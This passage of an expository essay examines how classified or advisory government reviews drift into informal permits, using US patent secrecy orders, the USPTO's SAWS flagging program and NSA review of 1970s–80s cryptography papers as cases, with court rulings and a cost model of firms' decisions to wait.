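# How classified government reviews become informal permits, from patent secrecy to frontier AI testing

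## How an optional review turns into a permit

Governments often review private technology before the public can buy or use it. Some of these reviews are part of a permit system, in which a statute forbids an activity until an agency approves it, the agency publishes what an applicant must show, and an applicant can appeal a refusal. In other reviews, officials look at a product, paper or business deal to advise its owner, run a test or spot a danger, and the owner remains legally free to go ahead. In the United States, national security officials have reviewed patent applications, academic papers on cryptography, encryption software, foreign investments, satellite images, computer chips and, since June 2026, the most capable AI models before their release. Much of this work is classified, so only people with a security clearance may see it.

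Drift is the change by which a review that officials set up to inform, advise or test comes to decide whether an activity may go ahead. It ends in an informal permit, an approval that firms must have in practice although no law requires it. A strict review is not drift, and neither is a launch that a company postpones because reviewers found a real fault and persuaded it to fix the fault. Four signs distinguish drift from these:

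1. Firms wait for a yes that the law does not require.
2. A refusal has consequences even though no official has issued a formal order.
3. The agency does not publish the criteria it applies.
4. The review yields no decision that a firm could appeal.

A healthy review may show one or two of these. Together they reinforce each other, because a firm that has received no order has nothing to challenge in court, and the agency therefore never has to explain its criteria to a judge.

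### Why firms start to wait

An advisory review usually gets its force from another legal power, held by the same agency or one that works with it. The law professor Lars Noah (2008), in *The Little Agency That Could*, described how this worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA could threaten to penalize a company or withhold a benefit to win "voluntary" compliance with a request it had no power to impose directly. Its warning letters alleged a violation and gave the company a short time to correct it. For drugs and medical devices, the FDA used to add that it had advised government buyers to stop dealing with the company in the meantime. The federal government was the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so few manufacturers could risk a dispute.

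Secret criteria add to the pressure because a firm that doesn't know the standard can't test its own product against it and proceed with some confidence. It has to ask. This problem is common even without secrecy. The *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), a statement to a US House committee, describes companies that spend heavily on an application, learn afterwards that the agency wanted something else, and respond by seeking answers in advance. A lawyer for home appliance makers told Parrillo, a Yale law professor, that without guidance the industry would be "cast adrift", and a former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission recalled spending 30 hours a week on the telephone answering companies' questions. The demand for approval comes from firms at least as much as from officials.

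Officials have good reason to take their time. They can expect an inquiry if they clear a product that later does harm, but if they hold back a harmless one for another month, they will hear from an annoyed company and nobody outside will ever know what was lost. So reviewers ask for one more test, and they seldom tell a company that the review was optional.

Customers and investors then help enforce the review. Once a few firms have clearance, a bank or a large buyer can demand it from the rest as an easy way to get evidence of safety. The delay costs the buyer nothing. After that, a missing clearance looks like a defect, whether or not any official regards it as one.

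Finally, most firms will need the same agency again. Noah cites a survey, reported by *Forbes* in 1993, in which 84% of respondents said they had dropped potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. Whether the FDA did retaliate was disputed, and after hearings in 1995 Representative John Dingell called the claims premature. Noah thinks the dispute hardly matters, because a company that believes the FDA retaliates will give way just as readily whether or not it does.

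An optional review can turn into a permit without anyone acting in bad faith. Parrillo interviewed 135 officials, industry representatives and advocates about guidance, the non-binding statements in which agencies explain how they will use their powers. He concluded that guidance can be powerfully coercive in identifiable circumstances, but that this effect is far from universal and officials typically do not intend it. He found interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, so his study is better evidence of how the pressure arises than of how often it does.

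### The decision to wait, in figures

A firm's choice comes down to a comparison. It waits for the review if

p × L > c × T

where p is the added risk that the government will stop it for skipping the review, L is the loss if that happens, c is the cost of one day's delay and T is the number of days the review takes. The left side is the expected cost of going ahead without clearance, and the right side is the cost of waiting for it.

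Suppose a hypothetical company loses $10 million for each day it holds back a product, so a 30-day review costs it $300 million. If it skips the review, it estimates a 5% risk that the government will stop the product, which would cost it $8 billion. The expected loss from skipping is $400 million, so the company waits. The break-even risk is $300 million divided by $8 billion, or 3.75%. Even a company that is 96% sure the government won't stop its product would therefore do slightly better to wait, provided that skipping the review added the remaining 4% risk.

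Each cause of drift changes one of these terms. A neighbouring legal power, nervous customers and the prospect of future dealings all raise L. Secret criteria raise p, or at least the company's estimate of it, because the company cannot rule out failing a test it has never seen. Cautious officials lengthen T, which should make waiting less attractive but often doesn't, because companies make the choice more than once. Suppose that on day 30 the reviewers ask for another 30 days. The company cannot recover the $300 million it has already spent, so it again compares an expected loss of $400 million with the $300 million cost of another 30 days, and waits. By day 60 it has spent $600 million to avoid an expected loss of $400 million, although each decision was sensible at the time. A review without a time limit can therefore last far longer than any firm would have accepted at the outset.

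Now suppose that a rule limits any stop to 20 days. At $10 million a day, the most the company can lose by skipping the review is $200 million. Waiting costs $300 million, so skipping the review costs less even if the government is certain to stop the company. This is true whatever a day of delay costs. If a stop can last at most S days and delay is the only loss, then L equals c × S, c cancels out, and the company waits only if p × S is greater than T. Since p cannot exceed 1, the company never waits when S is no longer than the review.

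This formula leaves out losses that a cap on the length of the stop can't prevent, such as a cancelled government contract or a customer who never returns. It also leaves out any harm the product might do to others. A government that accepts a 20-day cap therefore needs some other lawful and appealable way to block a product that turns out to be dangerous.

### What classification takes away

American administrative law gives firms several defences against a vague or shifting demand, and secrecy weakens each of them. Firms lose notice first, because an agency cannot publish a classified criterion. If a company learns of the criterion at all, it does so through employees with security clearances, who may not share it with uncleared colleagues or investors.

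When an optional review becomes a permit in practice, the public also loses its chance to comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed binding rule and answer the public's comments before the rule takes effect. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, as well as guidance. Parrillo explains that guidance is officially exempt because it does not bind anyone. That reason fails where firms have no practical choice but to comply, and if the guidance is classified, outsiders cannot tell that firms are in that position.

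A former official of the Environmental Protection Agency told Parrillo that his office's letters to individual companies got "passed around" in the industry until others relied on them, and another noted that companies could obtain such letters under the Freedom of Information Act. Private answers thus became something like public precedent. The Act exempts properly classified material, so in a classified review each company has only its own answer and cannot tell whether a competitor got a more favorable one. Parrillo regards unexplained case-by-case decisions as the worst outcome for transparency.

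Courts can still review these decisions, but only to a limited extent. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows court challenges only to "final" agency action, and a test result or a piece of advice rarely qualifies. When FDA warning letters led to lawsuits, the agency invariably argued that the dispute was not yet ripe for a judge, and Noah knew of only one case in which a court took up a challenge because of the interim freeze on government purchases. Classification makes a challenge harder, because the government may show its evidence to the judge alone or claim a privilege to withhold it altogether, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. A company can still contest a formal order when the evidence is secret, but it has little to challenge when an official has simply stayed silent.

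### What the courts have said about informal pressure

The leading case on informal pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc v. Sullivan* (1963), which is about paperback books. In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission "to encourage morality in youth". It could educate the public and recommend prosecutions, but it could not ban anything. The commission wrote on official stationery at least 35 times to Max Silverstein & Sons, the exclusive wholesaler in most of the state for several New York publishers. It listed titles it found "objectionable" for sale to readers under 18, thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions and added that the police had copies of the list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein pulled the books each time.

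Rhode Island argued that it had merely given advice. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. The majority accepted that Silverstein's refusal "would have violated no law", but found his compliance "not voluntary" because people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution. All four signs of drift were present. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, so the commission was applying a standard other than the legal one. There was also no provision "for judicial review of the Commission's determinations", according to a passage quoted in FIRE's *Bantam Books, Inc., et al. v. Sullivan et al*. Two years later, the Court took up a formal system of film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland*.

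Justice Harlan pointed out in dissent that the commission's lists did not enforce themselves, and that a distributor could sue or simply refuse and wait for a prosecution (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). He was right about the law but overlooked the wholesaler's incentives. Dropping one paperback cost a wholesaler a few sales, while a prosecution threatened his whole business, so even a tiny risk of prosecution was enough to make him comply. The publishers stood to lose far more when a title was dropped, but the wholesalers made the decision. The majority also limited its ruling in a way that matters for any honest review, by allowing officials to consult privately with a firm when their genuine purpose is to help it obey the law.

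The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in a private meeting that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to cut back. The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The test is whether the official's conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can meet that test, as can a threat to pursue them. The official's power over the listener is relevant, and the Court observed that voters are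 an especially poor check on what officials do in private. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reproduces much of the opinion.

Lower courts had been using four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists them as the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. The justices called these factors helpful guideposts but declined to make them a rigid test.

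This gives little protection to a company caught in an informal permit. Both cases depend on the suppression of speech, and a firm that is waiting to ship a product may have no speech claim. Both also require something that a reasonable person would take for a threat or an inducement, whereas an optional review can turn into a permit through customers' demands and an agency's silence. The NRA also lost its case despite winning on the principle. On remand, the federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, as Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reported. The Supreme Court turned down the NRA's appeal on February 23, 2026, nearly eight years after the suit began, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America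 v. Vullo*.

### Whether agencies should ever rule by threat

Most legal scholars treat informal threats as an abuse, but the Columbia law professor Tim Wu defended them in *Agency Threats* (2011) for industries that are changing rapidly, where the facts are unclear and unsettled. He argued that a formal rule made too early writes a guess into law for years, while doing nothing gives up public oversight as an industry is taking shape. A warning is quick and has fewer lasting effects if it proves mistaken. One of his examples was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their users.

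Jerry Brito (2014) replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that this is a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use existing emergency rulemaking procedures. He also described what happened after Powell's speech. The FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and closed the matter in return for a "voluntary" payment of $15,000. The company admitted no wrongdoing. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC lacked the authority to enforce such principles against Comcast.

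Brito argues persuasively that agencies have other tools, but an inquiry does nothing about a danger that may arrive next month, and here Wu's argument is strongest. However, Wu's case for threats weakens as the facts settle, and when a review is classified, outsiders can't tell whether they have settled. The threats he defends also specify the behaviour the agency wants. An internet provider that heard Powell's speech knew what to stop doing and could have contested it, whereas a company waiting on a secret test may not know what to change or how long the uncertainty will last.

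## 1917 to today: secrecy orders on patent applications

A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing a full description of it. Since the First World War, American officials have been able to suspend this exchange with a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose what the application describes. An order can apply even to an inventor who has no connection with the government.

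### How a wartime power became permanent

Congress first authorized secrecy orders on patent applications in 1917, for use only in wartime. In July 1940, with the United States still at peace, Congress dropped that condition and let the Commissioner of Patents withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reports that orders in force rose from 727 in December 1941 to 8,293 three years later. Officials deliberately erred toward secrecy. An Army lawyer wrote in 1941 that issuing one patent by mistake might hurt national defense more than holding back a hundred applications without good reason.

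After the war the commissioner lifted most of the orders at once, and by the end of 1945 only 799 remained. By mid-1951 the number had grown to 3,435, and the Defense Department wanted a permanent law. Congress had extended the 1940 power only for the duration of the war, so a formal peace would have ended the secrecy. The House passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 without debate, and President Truman signed it in February 1952.

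The Act limited each order to one year, and an agency could renew an order only if it decided again that the national interest required secrecy. A Navy patent lawyer had asked Congress to drop that limit because his board had tried annual reviews and lacked the staff for them. Congress kept the limit but suspended it during any national emergency the President declared and for six months afterwards. Truman had already declared one in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it stayed in effect until September 1978. As a result, no agency had to review its old orders for 27 years. When the National Emergencies Act ended the Truman emergency, the agencies reviewed their orders and renewed 3,300 of them, including one on an application from 1933.

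### One application's path through the system

Examiners with security clearances compare every new patent application with secret lists of sensitive fields supplied by the defense agencies. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a list from 1971, the most recent that the government has released in readable form. It includes chemical warfare agents, noise devices for psychological warfare, solar generators and inflatable rafts. In the 2009 edition, censors left only the broad headings legible, although Britain released a similar list from 2008 almost whole. If an engineer with no government contract applied for a patent on an inflatable raft, nothing on the American application form would warn them that it might interest the military.

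If an invention matches an entry on the screening list, the patent office refers the application to the agencies concerned. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications and referred 4,829. It issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 on applications that arrived with classification markings and 43 on applications without them.

The agency then decides whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". By law the agency's head makes this judgment, but the House committee found in 1980 that the Defense Department had delegated it far down the ranks. If the answer is yes, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The commissioner has no power to weigh the evidence and refuse.

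The order stops the engineer from describing the raft to anyone who doesn't already know about it. Wilful disclosure can bring a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent. The examiner still reviews the application, but if the raft qualifies, the office sends only a notice that it would grant a patent without the order. There are three types of order. The mildest aims to prevent unlawful exports and allows patent filings in certain countries, another requires the holder to handle the contents like any classified document, and a general order covers everything else.

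The engineer can ask for a permit to tell particular people, such as a possible buyer, about the invention, and the USPTO passes the request to the defense agency. The committee pointed out that this is difficult because the buyer has to take an interest before the engineer may explain what is for sale. The defense agency also decides any petition to lift the order, and the engineer can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after a refusal. Three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each time the order ended before the Secretary ruled. The USPTO now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order.

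An agency can renew a secrecy order every year without limit. In September 1970 the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation had made for the F-111 aircraft, partly because the technology had advanced. The secrecy order on the patent application for the same tiles lasted until February 1975. Under the armed services' own rules, any one service could request an order but all three had to agree to lift it, which made delays more likely.

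### How many orders are in force

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, has obtained the USPTO's yearly counts of secrecy orders through the Freedom of Information Act. The figures below for fiscal 2020 to 2024 come from its table *Invention Secrecy Activity*, and the earlier ones from its reports for 2013 and 2017. The last column counts what officials call "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors whose work the government has no stake in.

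| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (unofficial) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 row comes from two weaker sources, a video transcript called *Your patent sucks* and an online article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*. Their figures are consistent with the official total for 2024, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

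The 2024 total is well above the roughly 3,500 orders in force in 1980. It also exceeds the 6,149 in force at the end of 1958, the highest year-end figure the House committee gave for the three decades after the war. Agencies now lift very few orders. In 2006 they imposed 108 and lifted 81, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Over the five years from 2020 to 2024, they imposed 674 and lifted 81. The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, with 168 new orders, and the Air Force, with 113.

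Private inventors have seldom received secrecy orders, and they have received fewer in recent years. They received 53 in fiscal 2007, 43 in fiscal 2018 and an average of 15 a year from 2020 to 2024. The USPTO's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that the office received about 475,233 applications in fiscal 2025. Private inventors received 18 orders that year, or roughly one for every 26,000 applications. An inventor with no government ties therefore has little reason to fear an order or plan around one.

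### The 1980 inquiry and the claims for compensation

The House committee held its hearings two years after orders on two cryptography inventions drew wide press coverage. It found that Congress had never explained why the country needed invention secrecy in peacetime, and that no court had reviewed whether a particular order was justified. Although the Act gave the Secretary of Defense the main authority, his office sent nobody to testify, and the committee inferred that nobody there knew the law well enough. The committee urged Congress to replace an official's opinion with a more demonstrable standard of harm, and to consider letting the commissioner refuse a request, but Congress has made neither change.

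The committee criticized compensation most harshly, calling it "more illusory than real". Once the patent office has found an invention patentable, the inventor can claim payment from the agency that requested the order, and can sue if the offer is too low. Or the inventor can wait until the order ends and the patent issues, then go straight to court. Defense Department witnesses said the department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested tens of thousands of orders. The department had denied ten claims, settled three before a lawsuit and settled five during one. One other claim had led to a private bill in Congress, and ten were undecided.

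Some companies did collect large sums. In 1977 General Electric received $400,000 over a radar invention that was under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945, and another $875,000 for a license. But such payments mainly covered the government's use of an invention. Defense agencies argued that if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy, the inventor had lost nothing. That reasoning does not apply to inventors with private customers, such as David Pelton Moore, who invented a rubber-based explosive. He testified that an order in 1956 ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing it. The order lasted about a year. Moore later sued the government for allegedly using his invention, and was still waiting for a decision at age 102.

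Courts have been willing to hear some compensation claims. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), over a coating that hid objects from radar, a federal appeals court held that a judge could hold a closed trial while the secrecy order was still in force, if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. The government then settled for $305,000. Free speech claims have not succeeded. Nestor describes the inventors of a defense against heat-seeking missiles, who sued the Air Force for compensation and argued that the order had also violated the First Amendment. In 2015 a court dismissed the speech claim because the Air Force had already lifted the order. An inventor who sues earlier may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence or have a case dismissed. As a result, no court has decided whether the Act is constitutional.

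### Six months of silence

In 1941 Congress barred inventors from seeking a foreign patent on any American invention without a license. The 1951 Act limited that ban to the first six months after an inventor applies for a U.S. patent. If the government has not issued a secrecy order by then, the inventor may file abroad without a license.

The USPTO treats every patent application as a request for a license to file abroad. A company that wants to file abroad before it files at home can pay $235 for a fast decision. The office expects 6,948 of these fast-decision requests a year, plus 144 requests for retroactive licenses from people who mistakenly filed abroad without one.

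The six-month rule sets a fixed time limit and determines what happens when it runs out, so delays use up the government's review time rather than prolonging the inventors' wait, as they would under an open-ended review. In January 1980, about 27,000 applications were waiting for security screening, a backlog of 64 working days. Half of the six months could therefore pass before a defense agency saw a sensitive application. The patent office suspended a new processing step that had caused the backlog, and by the end of March the wait was down to 42 working days.

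The rule doesn't establish that an invention is harmless or that anyone examined it closely. The Act also sets no deadline for secrecy orders, so the government can still issue one in the eighth month, but an inventor who filed abroad in the seventh month did not break the law by doing so.

Secrecy orders are severe, but they have drifted little toward becoming informal permits. Inventors do not have to wait for approval, because they may publish or sell their inventions until an order arrives. A refusal is a written order with a legal basis. The system does fail to publish its criteria. The category list is secret, although the British example suggests that much of it need not be. Inventors have a legal right to appeal, but hardly any use it, and the agency that wanted the order decides the first stage.

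### The flag that applicants never saw

From 1994 to 2015 the same office ran a much less visible review, the Sensitive Application Warning System (SAWS), which was separate from the security screening. Examiners used it to alert managers before a patent issued on a sensitive subject, which mostly meant an embarrassing or contentious one. Kate Gaudry and Thomas Franklin, two lawyers who exposed the program through records requests, described how it worked in *The Demise Of SAWS And The Power Of Public Attention* (Law360, 2015). Its roughly 100 criteria included claims "of pioneering scope", inventions that might attract unwanted media coverage and "seemingly frivolous or silly subject matter". *U.S. ends program flagging 'sensitive' patent requests* (Chung, 2015) mentions AIDS vaccines and abortion devices.

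Once an examiner was ready to approve a flagged application, up to seven more officials could review the decision without telling the applicant. The law firm Fish & Richardson noted that the flag did not appear in the application's file, and that the office denied applicants' requests to learn whether it had flagged theirs.

The office told reporters in December 2014 that SAWS delayed applications by a few weeks at most, but its own data suggested longer delays. Among patents on applications from 2006, the flagged ones took an average of 6.0 years from filing to issue, compared with 3.5 years for all patents, according to IPWatchdog's *PTO Should Release SAWS Numbers Given Impact on Examination Process* (2015). Small businesses and individuals filed 80% of the flagged applications from 2014 but only about a quarter of all applications.

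Brian Staton, writing as a former insider in IPWatchdog (2014), replied that SAWS was a way to inform management and did not stall patents. The gap of two and a half years does overstate the delay the flag caused, because examiners flagged unusually broad and controversial applications, which would probably have taken longer anyway. Still, a review by seven more people after the examiner had decided must have taken some time, and the applicant could not find out how much.

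In its notice *Sensitive Application Warning System* (2015), the USPTO retired the program on March 2, 2015, three months after the lawyers' first article. The office said the program had flagged only about 0.04% of applications and had brought minimal benefit. Gilbert Hyatt, an inventor, learned only in June 2017 that his own applications had been flagged, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Seeks Dismissal of Class Action Inventor Suit Filed Over SAWS Program* (2019). He and another inventor, Paul Morinville, sued in 2019 and now allege that the office has revived SAWS. The USPTO denied this in January 2026 and called the program in question a quality study of sprawling patent families, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Says Quality-Control Measures Aren't Weaponization* (2026). In March a magistrate judge reopened evidence gathering after the Justice Department called the newer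 program "illegal" in a letter, though he added that the letter's "sensationalized characterizations" might be inaccurate (Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Ordered to Give More Details on 'Illegal' Program* (2026)).

SAWS had all four signs of drift. IPWatchdog's *Is the USPTO Flagging Selected Patent Applications for Extra Scrutiny—Again?* (2026) points out that the USPTO must by statute issue a patent to an applicant who is entitled to one. The additional sign-off was therefore an approval that the law did not require. The office could leave a flagged application pending without formally refusing it. It did not publish its criteria, and applicants could not appeal a flag they did not know about.

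A handful of records requests and some bad press ended SAWS. They worked because the office had kept its criteria private without classifying them. If the government had classified them, the lawyers might have received something like the 2009 category list, with its headings and redactions.

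## 1977 to 1987: the NSA and academic papers on cryptography

The government can impose a secrecy order on an invention only if someone applies for a patent on it. Most academics publish their ideas instead, and in the late 1970s this worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until then, governments had kept most serious work on cryptography, the science of codes, to themselves. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can read it. The NSA had no clear legal power to stop such papers, but by 1988 researchers had sent it more than 500 manuscripts to review.

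### A warning from a home address

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons, which also covered encryption devices and technical data about them. Meyer belonged to the IEEE and gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

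The IEEE went ahead with the session on October 10, which included work by Hellman and his students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Because of Meyer's letter, faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

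### Two secrecy orders and an unpublished opinion

The NSA did have a formal power over patents, and in April 1978 it used it against two private inventions within days of each other. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device with a federal research grant. He told the House Committee on Government Operations that he first heard of the secrecy order on the device by telephone, with several students in the room. His department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he now had to name the people he had sent it to. His chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the patent office lifted the order in June.

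The second order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners planned to sell. It lasted almost six months, until October 11. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, described the Davida order as a mistake by middle managers, since the material was already public. He had approved the Nicolai order himself. His staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought that in such cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". Inman then required a board of senior employees to approve any new request. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

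That left export law as the only apparent means of stopping a paper, and the Justice Department had already found a constitutional problem with it. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, dated May 11, 1978, Assistant Attorney General John Harmon concluded that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, when officials applied them to private scientists' ideas. He thought a requirement to submit papers before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. The department restated his main conclusion in a later memorandum.

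Researchers could have used this opinion in 1978, but the government did not publish it. A House subcommittee released it in February 1980. Inman disagreed with it and cited an appeals court ruling on exports of missile technology. The Justice Department replied that the ruling concerned blueprints and did not settle the question for ideas. Also in February 1980, the State Department announced that its rules did not require anyone to seek approval before publishing in the United States. The rules still required approval for talks that disclosed cryptographic technical data to foreigners. A researcher could therefore publish a result without approval but might need permission to explain it to a foreign colleague before publication.

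### Pressure through research grants

The NSA's most effective pressure on academics came through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of their research. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the foundation that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no law to support it. Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for technical comment, but he refused to accept reviews that said "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Three weeks later an NSA official thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of its grants. Weingarten's superior wrote to his own managers that he had not agreed to this.

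In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused, partly because he feared losing the money if the NSA tried to classify his results and he objected.

The story reached the press, and that December the foundation approved the grant with a new condition. Adleman had to let the foundation review any result that might need classifying, and hold back publication while it did so, for up to 60 days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the wording and negotiated a change before accepting a similar grant for Ronald Rivest, Adleman's colleague.

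### Inman's case for review

Inman began to argue his case in public, which no NSA director had done before. He gave an interview to the journal *Science* in 1978 and a speech in January 1979. He said scholars might rediscover the methods the NSA used to break foreign codes, which would lead foreign governments to improve their codes. Scholars might also publish the principles behind American code machines, which stay in use for decades. In 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Inman said that, "in candor," his concern was that the government had "too little" power, as quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*.

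He said any restriction on publishing in the United States should cover only a small core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. He also said the government should bear the burden of proof, obtain a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money. These safeguards went well beyond those in the Invention Secrecy Act, which does not require a judge to approve a secrecy order.

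Hellman replied that restricting public research would gain the NSA little. He argued that only poorer countries still lacked secure code equipment, and that they were acquiring it. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the agency could read about 4% of the messages it intercepted. The United States was the most computerized country in the world, so it had the most to gain from strong public encryption. Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because Inman said that his examples of real damage were secret and that only the congressional intelligence committees had seen them.

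### The voluntary scheme and Davida's dissent

After Inman called for a dialogue, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. None sought a security clearance for the work. Schwartz asked the others to accept provisionally, on faith, that public cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint before publication, without committing to one. By mid-September they still had not received the Justice Department's opinion that the existing rules were unconstitutional.

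The group rejected mandatory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial in the following form:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would return it promptly, explaining any changes it wanted "to the extent feasible".
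4. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal would remain free to ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, that a voluntary review could be the first step toward a compulsory one, and that the government could cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He also thought the greater danger was electronic spying on private companies, which needed good encryption to protect themselves.

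By Wallerstein's count, authors had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA by 1982. The agency objected to two and reached an agreement with the author in both cases. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives 35 papers and two objections by 1982, and more than 500 papers by the start of 1988. By then the agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". It therefore received roughly 80 papers a year from 1982 to 1987. The field had published fewer than 100 a year at the start of that period, so even allowing for its growth, a large share of researchers must have taken part.

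Neither Wallerstein nor Landau reports any penalty for an author who declined to submit a paper or make a change. But Landau, a computer scientist, mentions at least one researcher who did not publish because the NSA asked. Similar cases had occurred before the scheme began. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that a Bell Labs scientist had withdrawn an article on an obsolete cipher machine after a visit from the NSA. Deavours had also sent the agency his own paper on how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He asked for an answer in about two weeks, but an official called some three months later and asked him not to publish, "because 'it would hurt us'".

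The NSA itself was not satisfied with the scheme. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper could reach a journal's reviewers before NSA staff had read it.

### Classify it or leave it alone

Cryptography was part of a wider argument about whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to study the question. The panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that universities had been a minor source of the technology the Soviets had acquired. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) summarizes the panel's conclusion that secrecy meant to protect security would slow American science enough to harm security itself.

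The Corson panel recommended no restrictions on most university research. It made an exception for a small gray area of unclassified work that met all four of these conditions: the technology was moving quickly from theory to use, it had direct military applications, acquiring it would soon give the Soviets a significant military benefit, and no other country was likely to supply it. For that work, a research contract could require a scientist to send a manuscript to the funding agency when submitting it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them unless it classified the work.

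President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985. National Security Decision Directive 189 covered "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. To restrict such research at a university or laboratory that received federal money for it, an agency had to classify it, unless a statute allowed other limits on how scientists conducted or reported the work. An official who was worried about a paper therefore had to make a formal decision under written rules, and could no longer enforce a request to hold the paper back as a condition of funding.

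The directive did not cover research without federal funding, and export statutes still applied. It also did not change the Invention Secrecy Act, as three Israeli scientists discovered less than 16 months later.

### The order that lasted two days after the telephone calls

Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel had invented a way for a person or a smart card to prove its identity without revealing the secret it relies on. In a simplified version, a card holds a secret number s, and a public registry lists v = 1/s². All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a published number n. Nobody in the system knows the two large prime factors of n.

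1. The card picks a random number r and sends x = r².
2. The reader replies with 0 or 1 at random.
3. The card sends y = r if the reply was 0, or y = r × s if it was 1.
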